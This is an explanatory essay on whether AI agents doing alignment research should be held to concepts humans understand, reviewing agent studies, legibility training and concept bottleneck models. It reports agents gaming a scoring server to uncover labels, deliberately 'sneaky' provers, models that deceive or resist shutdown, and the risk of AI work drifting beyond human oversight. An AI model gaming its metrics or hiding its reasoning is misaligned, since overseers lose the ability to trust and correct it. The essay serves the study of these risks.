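# Should automated alignment researchers be confined to concepts humans understand?

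## What automated alignment researchers do and why their concepts are in question

An automated alignment researcher (AAR) is an AI agent that proposes ideas, runs experiments and reports results on how to make AI systems behave as intended. Alignment researchers study why trained models lie to users, flatter them or exploit loopholes in their instructions. They also look for training methods that prevent this, and try to estimate how safe a new system is before anyone relies on it. In 2026, researchers working with Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, let teams of Claude agents carry out parts of this work from first idea to final measurement. The agents did better than the humans they were compared with on the measures the researchers had chosen. Some of the agents' ideas were also ones that humans would probably not have had, which raises the policy question of whether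 such agents should be confined to concepts humans already understand.

Jan Leike, who then co-led OpenAI's work on alignment, described the plan behind AARs in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). Developers would train a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, then ask it to figure out how to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Leike added that a key piece of the plan was to work out how to align the automated researcher itself.

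### Concepts and ontologies

A concept, as used here, is a way of grouping cases or summarising data that a reasoner can apply to new cases and use to draw inferences. For example, sycophancy is a model's habit of giving in to what its user believes. Someone who has this concept can read a new conversation, tell whether the model gave in, and guess that the same model will also praise a bad essay if its author seems proud of it. An agent's ontology is the full set of concepts it uses to model the world. A physician in 1800 had fever and contagion in his ontology but not bacteria, so he could not have judged a treatment plan that depended on bacteria without first learning what they were.

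Conceptual invention, which means forming a concept that humans do not already have, is ordinary scientific work, and every concept in the alignment literature was once new. But when an AI invents a concept, people may be unable to understand it. A concept is human-legible if qualified people can apply it correctly to new cases and use it in inference. A concept that no human yet has is learnable if qualified people could acquire it within a stated amount of teaching, and alien if they could not. Confinement is a rule that an automated alignment researcher may use only human-legible concepts in some stated part of its work.

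### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

How much an unfamiliar concept matters depends on how people judge the work. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, adopts Leike's spectrum from crisp tasks to fuzzy ones. A crisp task has clear success criteria, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer is right. Proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment are both crisp tasks. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith uses the term "number-go-up" for research judged mainly by whether a quantitative metric improved.

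A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. People can still judge some fuzzy tasks well, such as whether a picture shows a bus, even though they cannot say exactly what makes it a picture of a bus. The problem is fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, which Bowkis and colleagues call hard to supervise.

Alignment research has many of these because a team cannot put a powerful model into use and wait to see whether it does serious harm. The team has to work with proxies, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and probes of a model's internal states, and then judge what they imply. A safety assessment combines many such results into an overall judgement of how likely a new AI system is to be safe. Making a model more capable is easier to test, since a team can train it, run a benchmark (a standard test with a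 score), adjust and repeat. Both of the Anthropic studies deliberately stay close to the crisp end of the spectrum, and their results have to be read with that in mind.

### Nine agents on weak-to-strong supervision

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the agents an open problem called weak-to-strong supervision. A small, weak teacher model labels the training data, with many mistakes, and a larger, more capable student model learns from those labels. The agents had to find a training method that brings out as much of the student's ability as possible despite the teacher's errors. The set-up imitates a future in which humans, as the weak teachers, have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. The teacher and student were open models with about 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, and in the main task the student had to predict which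 of two chatbot replies people prefer.

Success has a number, the "performance gap recovered" or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy when it is trained on correct labels. Suppose the weak teacher picks the preferred reply 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a gap of 20 points. A student that reaches 64.6% has recovered 4.6 of those points, a PGR of 0.23, and one that reaches 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97.

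Two of the study's authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of agent time in total and costing about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and had access to a remote server that returned a PGR for every set of predictions. The agents shared findings on a forum and passed code to one another. Each started from a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using tools that inspect a model's internals or reweighting the training data, and received no further guidance.

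Giving the agents only light direction seems to have helped. In development runs, a prescribed workflow (propose, plan, code, test, analyse) led to worse results than no workflow, although Wen and colleagues did not confirm this at full scale. Agents given no direction at all converged on a few ideas and made much less progress, though Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a plain-language account of the study, reports that their final score was still almost three times the human one.

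The comparison with the two humans favours the agents, because the humans were tuning known recipes while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues concede that this turned the test set into a set for choosing among methods, and a winner picked this way scores higher than it would on fresh data. Some agents cheated, for example by changing a single answer and seeing whether the PGR rose or fell, which revealed the correct label. Anthropic reports that the team detected and disqualified such entries, that the best method kept part of its advantage on mathematics and coding data, and that a trial on a production model showed no significant gain. It also warns that the problem was "unusually well-suited to automation", since it has one objective measure of success. So the study is good evidence that agents can search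 for methods productively when a score guides them, but weak evidence about the rest of alignment research.

### Ten alignment failures and 28 human researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents work closer to what developers do every day. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on post-training, the stage at which developers adjust the behaviour of a model already trained on bulk text. They targeted ten known failures, including sycophancy, deception, power seeking, leaking private information and jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's refusals).

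For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five AARs then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an AAR read the survey and the current leaderboard, chose a method and described it in a "mini-paper" before testing it. Monitoring models compared the paper with the code and enforced the rules, which banned using benchmark data or copying from a stronger model. The AAR then trained a small open model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored it. Chen and colleagues wanted each method written up in a form that a person could understand and perhaps verify, because the agents produce far more methods than people could rerun.

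Like the PGR, the score on each benchmark is the share of a gap that the new method closes, here the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks. A method that closes 0.9 of the gap on one benchmark and 0.4 on another gets √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6, and a method that closes none of the gap on one benchmark gets zero overall. On all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger.

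Twenty-eight human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas on seven of the ten failures. Each had up to eight hours. The best AAR method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. Chen and colleagues rightly decline to call this a direct comparison, because the humans submitted one idea and never saw how it scored, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Human ideas scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities on only four of the seven failures, and on those four the agents took 8.6 hours to pass the best human idea.

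A starker and more widely repeated comparison comes from *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers. It reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the human researchers closed 20%. The human figure is the average over six people's proposals. The same summary reports that the agents beat the best human proposal by 20%.

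The study's wording also differs between versions, and the preprint's more cautious wording is the one to trust. The full report on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, leaves the restriction to "well-characterized" failures out of its title and omits from its abstract that the human ideas were "one-shot". Its results section describes the methods as "preserving" general capability, while the preprint uses "largely preserving". The qualifier is needed because, according to the blog's own appendix, scores on an instruction-following test fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and the check for lost capability was too coarse to reject drops of that size.

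Two further results matter for what follows. When Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let 30 others choose their own direction, both groups ended up at about the same level. And in a trial nearer to the original plan, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8, one that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In 60 hours it found a set of about 2,400 training examples that brought the model to 65% on a behavioural audit, against 72% for the version that Anthropic released. (Anthropic rounds the set to "just over 2,000" examples.)

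Other work from the second half of 2026 gives a less favorable view of the agents' originality. The French technology site Clubic, in *Anthropic montre comment une IA peut désormais améliorer d'autres IA*, cites Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, co-author of a study in which agents failed to carry out open-ended research by themselves. They dropped promising leads too early and ignored outside feedback, though the study covered only two agent-written papers. *Aligning Autoresearch* (30 October 2026), which covers agents that design benchmarks, reports that humans still play a pivotal role, above all in coming up with ideas.

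In the largest trial, which was not about alignment, nearly a thousand agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies between August and November, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (*Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом*, 2026). Two AI judges compared 202 of these studies with human preprints. They rated the agents' work higher for experimental rigour (9.02 against 7.00 out of 10) and lower for novelty (7.05 against 7.45), and the organisers noticed that the agents often picked familiar topics. AI judges may not judge novelty reliably, but the lower score agrees with the other reports. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) uses the April set-up to study persuasion and deception between agents. Two AARs with rival research directions share a forum and can influence each other only through the findings they post.

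### "Alien science"

Little of this work looks alien so far. In the August study, 98% of the methods against sycophancy used one published technique, and 95% of those against power seeking used another. A language model scored the novelty of the winning methods at 39 for sycophancy and 42 for power seeking, only slightly above the human ideas at 36 and 41. The methods did grow more complex over each run, whereas in April complexity rose early and then levelled off while the PGR kept rising. But a complex method isn't necessarily an unfamiliar one. A patient reader can still check a method that combines twenty known tricks, though the work is tedious.

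The worry is about the future, and Wen and colleagues raised it themselves under the heading "Alien science". They describe most of the agents' ideas as intuitive and simple, and a few as alien, such as a method called Overlap Density. By "alien" they mean that humans would not have considered the idea. This is a weaker condition than the definition above, since they report that all the ideas remain understandable. The agents drew on familiar signals, such as a model's outputs, its internal states and its consistency, and on standard probability and information theory. Understanding and verifying a solution took the team far less time than inventing one would have.

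They do not expect this to last. Wen and colleagues write that if developers reward only outcomes, hard-to-verify ideas will eventually appear, and then "science is no longer about understanding but merely hill-climbing", which means repeatedly changing the method and keeping whatever scores higher. As a remedy, they suggest legibility training, which rewards an AI system for output that its reader can follow and check. Anthropic adds that ideas could become corrupted in ways humans find hard to catch. Neither text offers evidence for the forecast. It rests on the plausible argument that an agent rewarded only for its score has no reason to keep its work understandable to its readers.

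This may be tolerable on crisp tasks, because the score still shows whether a method works, at least on the test at hand. On fuzzy tasks, readers have to rely on their own judgement. Bowkis and colleagues describe a later stage of automation in which agents devise new research paradigms and metrics and increasingly write the safety assessments too. These might resemble human ones at first, then drift towards concepts and structures that people do not know. Whoever has to approve the next system would then be reading an argument in terms they cannot apply to any new case.

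### Four possible answers

A developer could take one of four positions on whether to confine AARs to concepts humans understand. It could confine them so that people can judge their work, and accept the loss of any discoveries that need other concepts. It could leave them unconfined, because the hardest alignment problems may need ideas nobody has had yet, and rely on checking results instead. It could confine them in part, for instance only where their work feeds into a safety assessment, or in stages, letting in new concepts a few at a time after humans have learned and tested each one. Or it could expect the issue to fade, on the view that many kinds of mind, humans included, learn approximately the same high-level concepts from the same world. This view is called the natural abstraction hypothesis, and if it holds for the concepts that alignment research needs, confinement would rule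 out almost nothing.

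## What makes a concept legible to humans

All four positions assume that somebody can tell whether people understand a concept. This is hard because people often believe they understand an idea until they have to use it. The philosopher Nicholas Shea, in *Concept-metacognition*, compares concepts to physical tools, which can be more or less dependable for sorting cases, learning, generalising and planning. If concepts are tools, the way to find out whether someone has one is to watch them use it.

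The same view helps explain why a machine might have concepts that people lack. In *What are concepts for, and how to deal with alien concepts* (2015), a post in his "Concept Safety" series, Kaj Sotala argues that creatures form concepts largely because it is useful to group situations by the rewards they lead to. His example is an agent that DeepMind trained to play Atari games. In Space Invaders, the agent's internal representations of two screens are close together when the expected future score is similar, even if the screens look quite different. A human player would more likely sort the same screens by ships and shields. If Sotala is right, an AAR rewarded for a score will group training examples by whatever helps the score, and the groups may match no human category. He adds that rewards only partly explain human concepts, because people also form concepts out of curiosity.

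### Four tests

Suppose an AAR comes up with a new concept and someone teaches it to a human researcher. Four tests would show whether she understands it.

A person who has learned a concept should be able to apply it to new cases. To test this, an examiner gives her 20 cases that weren't used in the teaching, half of them instances of the concept. Someone who guesses will get 17 or more right about once in 800 tries, so 17 is a reasonable pass mark.

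A person who understands a concept should be able to draw inferences with it. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* uses the example of a pawn in chess. Calling a piece of wood a pawn commits the speaker to rules about how any pawn may move, so someone who can point out the pawns but doesn't know how they move does not have the concept.

A person who understands a concept should notice when someone misuses it. If a report counts every agreement between a model and its user as sycophancy, including those where the user was right, she should object. This is probably the most useful of the four abilities for anyone who reads AARs' reports.

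Finally, she should be able to teach it to a colleague, who then takes the other three tests. Some experts sort cases reliably but cannot explain how, so nobody else can check their judgement or replace them.

The examiner also needs an answer key. Experienced people can supply one for an old concept, but when an AAR has just invented the concept, the AAR is at first the only authority, and a person who agrees with it on every case may have learned its mistakes too. An experiment is a better source. If the concept is supposed to pick out harmful training examples, the examiner can delete the ones the researcher picked, retrain the model and see whether it improves. Fuzzy tasks often don't allow such an experiment, and the best substitute is then agreement between people who learned the concept separately. Their agreement is evidence that they share a concept, but not that the concept is any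 good.

### Which people, and how much teaching

*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* uses the example of a modern physicist who arrives in the year 500 with some electronics and struggles to explain how they work. The best mathematicians of the time could not have understood a transistor in an afternoon, but some of them probably could have with ten years of lessons. So the claim that a concept is beyond human understanding has no definite meaning unless it specifies which humans, how much time they have and what kind of teaching they get.

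Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) make a similar point in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. Drawing on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, they argue that people can learn a new concept only if it lies within the range of what they can do with help but not alone. Their example is an experiment in which four chess grandmasters learned concepts from the program AlphaZero. They call these concepts "alien, but learnable", though in the terms used here a learnable concept is not alien. All four players had won world championship titles, however, and an average club player might have learned nothing from the same lessons.

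A developer therefore has to choose a group of people (say, alignment researchers with two years' experience), a pass mark on the four tests, and a limit on teaching time (say, ten hours with a tutor). A concept is then legible if members of the group already pass, learnable if nobody holds it yet but members of the group would pass within the time limit, and alien if they would still fail.

A verdict of "alien" is always less certain than a verdict of "learnable", because a failure may only mean that the teaching was bad, while several people passing is conclusive. A developer can also cheat by picking the most gifted readers it can find or raising the time budget from ten hours to a thousand, which would make almost any concept count as learnable. To prevent this, the developer should write down the time budget and how it will choose readers before the AAR has produced anything the developer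 would like to use.

### Four things people confuse with legibility

People can read a text without understanding the concept it relies on. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) describes teaching language models invented words and then having the models explain them in plain English. Some explanations contained what the researchers call machine-only synonyms, ordinary words that seem unrelated to a human reader but cause similar behaviour in the model. Such a word does not help a person judge whether the concept applies to a new case. An AAR could likewise write a report in good English that relies on a concept its readers lack.

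People can also check a result without understanding the concept behind it. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo surprised experts with the 37th move of its second game against Lee Sedol, and went on to win. Anyone could check that it had won, but Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim write that the general concept behind the move is still not understood. People can likewise check a high PGR, or a proof that a computer has verified line by line, without understanding the concepts behind it. Conversely, everyone knows what honesty is, but it is very hard to check whether a model will stay honest once it has a chance to do serious harm.

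A definition in familiar words isn't enough either. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) tested seven models on 32 concepts. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, but often failed to use the ones they had just defined. Models that met a stricter standard, which required several correct classifications as well as the definition, did only modestly better on ten further questions. People may not fail in this way, so the finding is only a caution about human understanding. It applies directly to AARs, though, because an agent that defines its new concept clearly may not be using the concept as defined.

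One of the published methods from the April study shows the difference on a small scale. It relies on "epiplexity", the drop in a model's error on a training example between the first and last time the model sees it. A reader who knows only this one-line definition still cannot say which examples will score high, or why a low score should be a reason to distrust a label.

An AI system's motivations are a separate matter from its concepts. In an essay on the fear that AI systems will be too alien to be safe, Carlsmith argues that safe motivations need not involve human-like concepts or drives, as long as the system turns down opportunities to go rogue in the dangerous situations it actually meets. He compares such a system to an image classifier, which can make mistakes no human would make and still be reliable enough to use. Human concepts also don't guarantee safe motivations. A model trained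 on human text learns early what honesty means, but it can know this without caring about honesty. Carlsmith observes that when current models deceive people or resist shutdown, they mostly do so for reasons people can understand, such as completing the task.

Rane, Bruna and colleagues, in *Concept Alignment*, seem to disagree with Carlsmith, since they argue that AI systems and people must align their concepts before anyone can try to align values. But Carlsmith has a more modest goal than shared values. He wants systems that follow instructions without going rogue, and he thinks strange concepts are tolerable for that purpose. He admits that the stranger a system's motivations are, the harder it is for people to predict how they will apply in a given case. Confinement, however, concerns the concepts an automated alignment researcher uses in its research, and one with bad motives could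 do plenty of damage with familiar concepts.

### Overlap Density

Overlap Density, the method that Wen and colleagues single out as alien, is the best available case for trying the tests. It is a rule for choosing which half of the weak teacher's labelled examples to train the strong student on.

The method starts from embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers with which a model represents an input, and inputs that the model treats as similar have similar lists. The method takes its embeddings from the strong model before any training on the task, and gives each example four scores:

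- How predictable is the teacher's label? The method sets aside some of the examples, trains a simple classifier on the rest to guess the teacher's labels from the embeddings, and then tries it on the examples it set aside.
- How many of the example's nearest neighbours have the same label from the teacher?
- How close are those neighbours? An example in a crowded region scores higher than an oddity.
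- How sure is the teacher? The preference peaks where the teacher gives one answer a probability of about 89%. According to the comments in the published pseudocode, a teacher that is too confident may be relying on a shortcut, and one that is too uncertain adds noise.

The method puts the four scores on a common scale, takes their weighted sum and keeps the top-scoring half of the examples, balanced between the two possible answers. Suppose the teacher rates reply A above reply B with 90% confidence, the simple classifier also picks A, and nine of ten close neighbours have the same label. The method would probably keep that example. If the classifier picked B and only two of the ten neighbours had the teacher's label, that label may well be wrong, and the method would probably drop the example.

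A machine-learning researcher should do well on the tests. She can't see an embedding by reading two chatbot replies, but given the four scores, she can say which examples the method is likely to keep. She can also work out consequences the description doesn't state. If the teacher makes the same mistake on a whole class of similar examples, the neighbours will all have the same wrong label, and the method will tend to keep it. She would therefore object to a report that recommended Overlap Density for a teacher with a consistent bias, and could explain why to a colleague. Wen and colleagues did not run tests like these, but their statement that all the agents' ideas remain understandable is consistent with a pass.

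It is less obvious what is unfamiliar about the method. Statisticians have long used classifiers, neighbours, density and measures of uncertainty. If Overlap Density is read as a recipe that adds up these four known signals, it contains no new concept. It can also be read as the name of a single property that some examples have and others lack, with the four scores as indicators of it. In that case, somebody who has the concept should be able to say what the property is, but nobody has yet done so. Wen and colleagues describe it as how well the teacher's label fits the strong model's internal structure. This covers the classifier and neighbour scores but not the other two, because density does not depend on the label and the teacher's confidence does not depend on the strong model.

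The name "overlap density" makes matters worse because humans had already used it for something else. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) defines it as the share of training examples that contain both an easy pattern, which the weak teacher can use, and a hard pattern, which only the strong student can learn. For example, some film reviews might contain both the word "terrible" and irony. The teacher labels them correctly because of the word. The student learns from those correct labels to recognise the irony as well, and can then judge reviews where irony is the only clue.

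This concept supports inference well. It implies that more overlapping examples will help the student greatly but the teacher hardly at all, and that the student will improve mainly on examples with only the hard pattern. Shin and colleagues confirmed the second prediction on artificial data. With language models, they found that the student generally improved as the share of overlapping examples rose, but could end up worse than its teacher when there were too few. *The Overlap Paradigm*, a capstone project for an introductory course on AI alignment, explains the concept to newcomers, which suggests that people can also teach it.

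To find the overlapping examples, Shin and colleagues first set aside those on which the teacher has little confidence, since these probably contain only the hard pattern. They then search the rest for examples whose embeddings resemble those of the ones set aside. The agents' method does not include this comparison. A researcher who knew the 2024 paper would naturally take the agents' term to mean that the selected examples contain both kinds of pattern, and she might well be wrong. Wen and colleagues do not mention the paper, so it is unclear whether the agent borrowed the name. But people had already thought of choosing data for weak-to-strong training by comparing the teacher's confidence with the structure of embeddings, so "alien" seems a strong word for the method.

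The example also doesn't suggest that strange ideas work better. Overlap Density reached a PGR of 0.75, which ranks third among the five methods that Wen and colleagues describe in detail (the others scored 0.93, 0.78, 0.68 and 0.62). They chose these five because they found them interesting, so the list can't show how many of the agents' ideas were unfamiliar or how well the unfamiliar ones did on average.

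### Temperature, and concepts that outgrow their use

People used thermometers for well over a century before anyone had a theory of thermodynamics. An instrument maker in 1750 could measure the temperature of any new liquid, predict from the reading that water was about to freeze, and teach an apprentice to do the same. By the tests, he had the concept of temperature even though he had no idea what temperature was. This seems right, since a definition that required a finished theory would make most of science illegible.

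Someone in 1750 would have failed some questions about misuse of the concept of temperature, because few people then distinguished temperature from the amount of heat in a body. The chemist Joseph Black drew that distinction in the 1760s, pointing out that melting ice absorbs a great deal of heat while its temperature stays the same. In 1750, temperature was legible for talking about the weather but much less so for designing a steam engine. An examiner should therefore draw test cases from the range in which the automated alignment researcher will use the concept.

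Sotala describes similar changes. Young children do not distinguish the volume of a glass from its height, but later they learn to. Landowners knew what it meant to own land until aircraft arrived, and then nobody could say whether a plane overhead was trespassing. Sotala guesses that people settled this by asking which answer best served what they already valued. So a concept that everybody understands can become unclear in new cases, and an AAR that works far from familiar cases could make even an ordinary word unclear in this way.

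### Features without names, and the case for new words

In 2017 OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a neural network whose activity tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". People have the concept of sentiment, but that does not make the unit's own concept legible. To pass the tests, a person would have to predict the unit's activity on new texts, including odd ones, and the word "sentiment" may mislead her when that activity differs from human judgement.

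Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would give the machine's version of a human concept its own name, such as "sentiment" with a subscript M, as a reminder that it probably differs from the human one in ways nobody has worked out. They argue more broadly that people need new words to understand AI. They assume that human and machine concepts differ, even where they appear to be the same. A word for a machine's concept saves people from repeating a long description every time they refer to it, and they can combine it with other words, as English speakers did with "house" to make "houseboat" and "courthouse". Words also tend to settle at a useful level of detail, because people stop using those that are too narrow to apply often or too vague to be informative.

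The most direct objection is that existing words are enough, since people can always explain a new idea at greater length. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim concede that this may be possible for any concept, but reply that doing without the short word stifles communication. Others would prefer an exact map of a network's circuits to any vocabulary. Hewitt and colleagues reply that biologists have mapped the whole nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* and still do not understand it in any meaningful way. A third objection is that although humans and machines now divide up the world differently, the gap will close as models grow. Hewitt and colleagues answer that people will still be unable to reason about adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a model go badly wrong. They also expect machines with superhuman abilities to widen the gap.

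The concession about long descriptions weakens the claim in the paper's title. If every concept has some description in existing words, then relying on those words makes understanding slower and harder, but not impossible. The paper also grants that people can refer to a concept by name before they understand it, so coining a word for a concept doesn't prove that the concept is legible. Still, Overlap Density is a good example of the confusion the proposal is meant to prevent. Readers would have had a warning not to assume that the agents' version meant what Shin and colleagues meant if a label had marked it as a machine's concept. A rule against new words would not prevent this confusion, because an AAR could follow the rule and still use old words in new senses.

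### Concepts that only a few people hold

*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* predicts that advanced AI will keep roughly human concepts for everyday things such as dogs and chairs, because there may be no better way to pick them out. It also predicts new concepts in mathematics and fundamental theory, and in specialised activities that need their own vocabulary. Alignment research involves a lot of both, and usually only a few people will understand a new concept in such a field at first.

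Suppose six researchers who have worked with an AAR for a year pass every test on one of its concepts, but the people who review the safety assessment fail. The concept is legible to the researchers, but the reviewers' understanding should be what counts, because the decision rests on their judgement. The reviewers could take the researchers' word for it, but with less justification than patients have for trusting surgeons. Surgeons learn from many teachers and see how their patients fare, while the six researchers all learned the concept from the same AAR and may share its mistakes.

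## What a confinement rule would cover and how it could be enforced

Reviewers who have to approve a safety assessment usually see only an AAR's report. Most of the agent's work happens before it writes the report, and a developer that wants to confine the agent to human-legible concepts has to decide how much of that work the rule covers. A rule could apply to any of four things:

- final reports, meaning the methods, results and arguments that the AAR hands over to people
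- working notes, meaning whatever it writes along the way, including its step-by-step reasoning, experiment logs and messages to other agents
- internal representations, the patterns of numbers inside the model that produce its text
- metrics and goals, where the AAR chooses for itself what to measure and what to aim for

### One agent under four rules

One agent found Overlap Density, a method for choosing which of the weak teacher's examples to keep. Its report would probably satisfy a confinement rule, since a machine-learning researcher can learn the method's four scores.

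Now suppose the agent kept running into a group of examples that spoiled its results, and called them "type K" in its notes. Other agents on the forum adopted the label, but no person can tell which new examples belong to type K. The notes would fail, although the report would still pass because the finished method doesn't use the term. People could still use the method, but they couldn't find out why the agent gave up on a dozen others. Wen and colleagues count the full record of failed attempts among the benefits of AARs, since human scientists mostly publish what worked. A private vocabulary would undermine much of that benefit.

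The agent's internal representations might also break the rule. If its network represents a single property behind the four scores that nobody has named yet, the agent is using a concept people lack, even though its report lists four familiar statistics. A rule about internal representations would also have to specify whose representations it covers. Overlap Density works on embeddings from the student model, which the agent uses only as a tool, and extending the rule to tools would forbid most of machine learning.

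The agent passes on metrics and goals because people chose the PGR and anyone can learn what it measures. But if the agent proposed judging future methods by their average overlap score instead, and then reported raising that average from 0.4 to 0.9, readers could not say what had improved, however clear the report was.

### Legibility training and its cost

Wen and colleagues propose legibility training for AARs, and two of them, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jan Leike, had already tried a form of it at OpenAI. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues began with a model from the GPT-4 family and rewarded it only for correct answers to grade-school mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, tackled each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI's summary for general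 readers, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors checking these solutions as checking less optimised ones.

The remedy was a game between two models. A large model, the prover, writes solutions. A much smaller one, the verifier, scores how likely each solution is to be correct, and stands in for a human reader. The verifier typically had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute. Each round of the game has three steps:

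1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using problems with known answers.
2. The prover receives problems and a role. In the helpful role it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role for incorrect solutions that do so.
3. The researchers add the prover's new solutions, including the successful tricks, to the verifier's training data. Both models then start again from their original state.

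The reward that worked best compares each solution with others that the prover wrote for the same problem in the same role. Let v be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of the batch. Then

reward = v if v > 0 and the solution suits the role; −v if v > 0 and it does not; −1 if v ≤ 0.

Suppose four solutions written in the helpful role score 2, 1, 0 and −1. Subtracting the average of 0.5 gives v values of 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. If the top solution is correct, it earns 1.5, and if the second is wrong, it earns −0.5. The third earns −1 even if it is correct, which is less than the wrong but convincing solution above it. Kirchner and colleagues found that training went worse with a reward that put correctness first. However, punishing correct solutions for being unconvincing may be one reason legible provers are less accurate.

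To find out whether people benefited, Kirchner and colleagues asked 75 contractors to judge solutions in at most 45 seconds each, and collected almost 16,000 judgements. Over the rounds, the contractors became faster and more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as those of the original model, which had learned from human-written derivations, and far more of them were correct. But OpenAI reports that the game improved accuracy only half as much as training for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the final accuracies at 60% for the game and 80% for training for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax". It comes from writing clearly, and the loss from lacking a useful concept would add to it.

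Legibility here means that a reader can tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Kirchner and colleagues explicitly set aside how the prover reached its answer, so a solution can be legible even if the reader never sees the concepts behind it. The training favours familiar concepts only because a weak verifier is unlikely to follow unfamiliar ones.

The method also depends on an answer key. Fuzzy research tasks have none, so a developer might be tempted to reward an AAR just for convincing its verifier. Kirchner and colleagues tried this on their mathematics problems. The verifier became harder to fool, up to a point, but human checkers did not improve significantly in a small pilot with design flaws. The verifier's size also matters. Training became unstable and produced gibberish when the verifier was 10,000 times smaller than the prover. When the two were the same size, the prover became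 accurate but hard to follow.

Kim and Lee have since reduced the loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. A solver learns only to get the right answer, and a translator then rewrites its solution in a form that a small verifier can check. On 1,024 test problems the solver reached 57.0% and the translator 56.9%, against 22.3% for a single prover trained in the older way. The older method did unusually badly here, which Kim and Lee concede may be partly because their version gave the prover no room to reason before writing its proof. The study used small models and shows that the accuracy loss is avoidable, at least on easy mathematics. It had no human checkers, so it doesn't show whether people can follow the translator's solutions.

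A translator also can't show how the solver reached its answer. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it ends in the same answer as the original, so a faithful translation could take a completely different route. This hardly matters for a mathematics problem, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how it was found. It matters more for an AAR's report on why a training method works, because readers may rely on the explanation when they apply the method to a new model.

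Kirchner and colleagues had suggested such a translator themselves, partly out of concern that any training pressure on a model's reasoning text might make the model better at hiding its intentions. A developer that rewards an AAR for tidy, familiar notes may therefore get notes that look human but leave out whatever would have lowered the agent's reward. The translator avoids this danger because the solver's notes stay unchanged, including any parts that people cannot read.

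### Models that predict only through human concepts

Legibility training works on text. Concept bottleneck models apply confinement inside a neural network, by forcing every prediction through a layer of concepts that people have named in advance. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues describe such a model as two functions in sequence:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

The function g turns an input x, such as a knee x-ray, into estimates ĉ of the concepts, and f turns these estimates into the prediction ŷ. Since f doesn't receive the x-ray itself, any information it uses from the x-ray has to pass through the concept estimates.

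Suppose g reads an x-ray and gives joint-space narrowing a value of 2 and bone spurs a value of 1, and f computes

severity = 0.2 + 0.8 × narrowing + 0.5 × spurs = 0.2 + 1.6 + 0.5 = 2.3.

A radiologist who sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image can correct the model in her own terms by setting the spur's value to 0, which lowers the severity to 1.8.

Koh and colleagues trained such models in three ways. In the independent version, f learns from the true concept values, and in the sequential version from g's estimates. In the joint version, f and g learn together by minimising

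(error in the prediction) + λ × (total error in the concepts),

where a larger λ keeps the concepts closer to their human labels. They compared these with a standard network and with a "multitask" network that predicts the concepts alongside its answer without having to use them. One task was grading arthritis from about 36,000 knee x-rays with ten concepts, and the other was telling apart 200 bird species with 112 attributes such as wing colour.

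| Model | Typical error in arthritis grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Multitask network | 0.425 | 16.2% |

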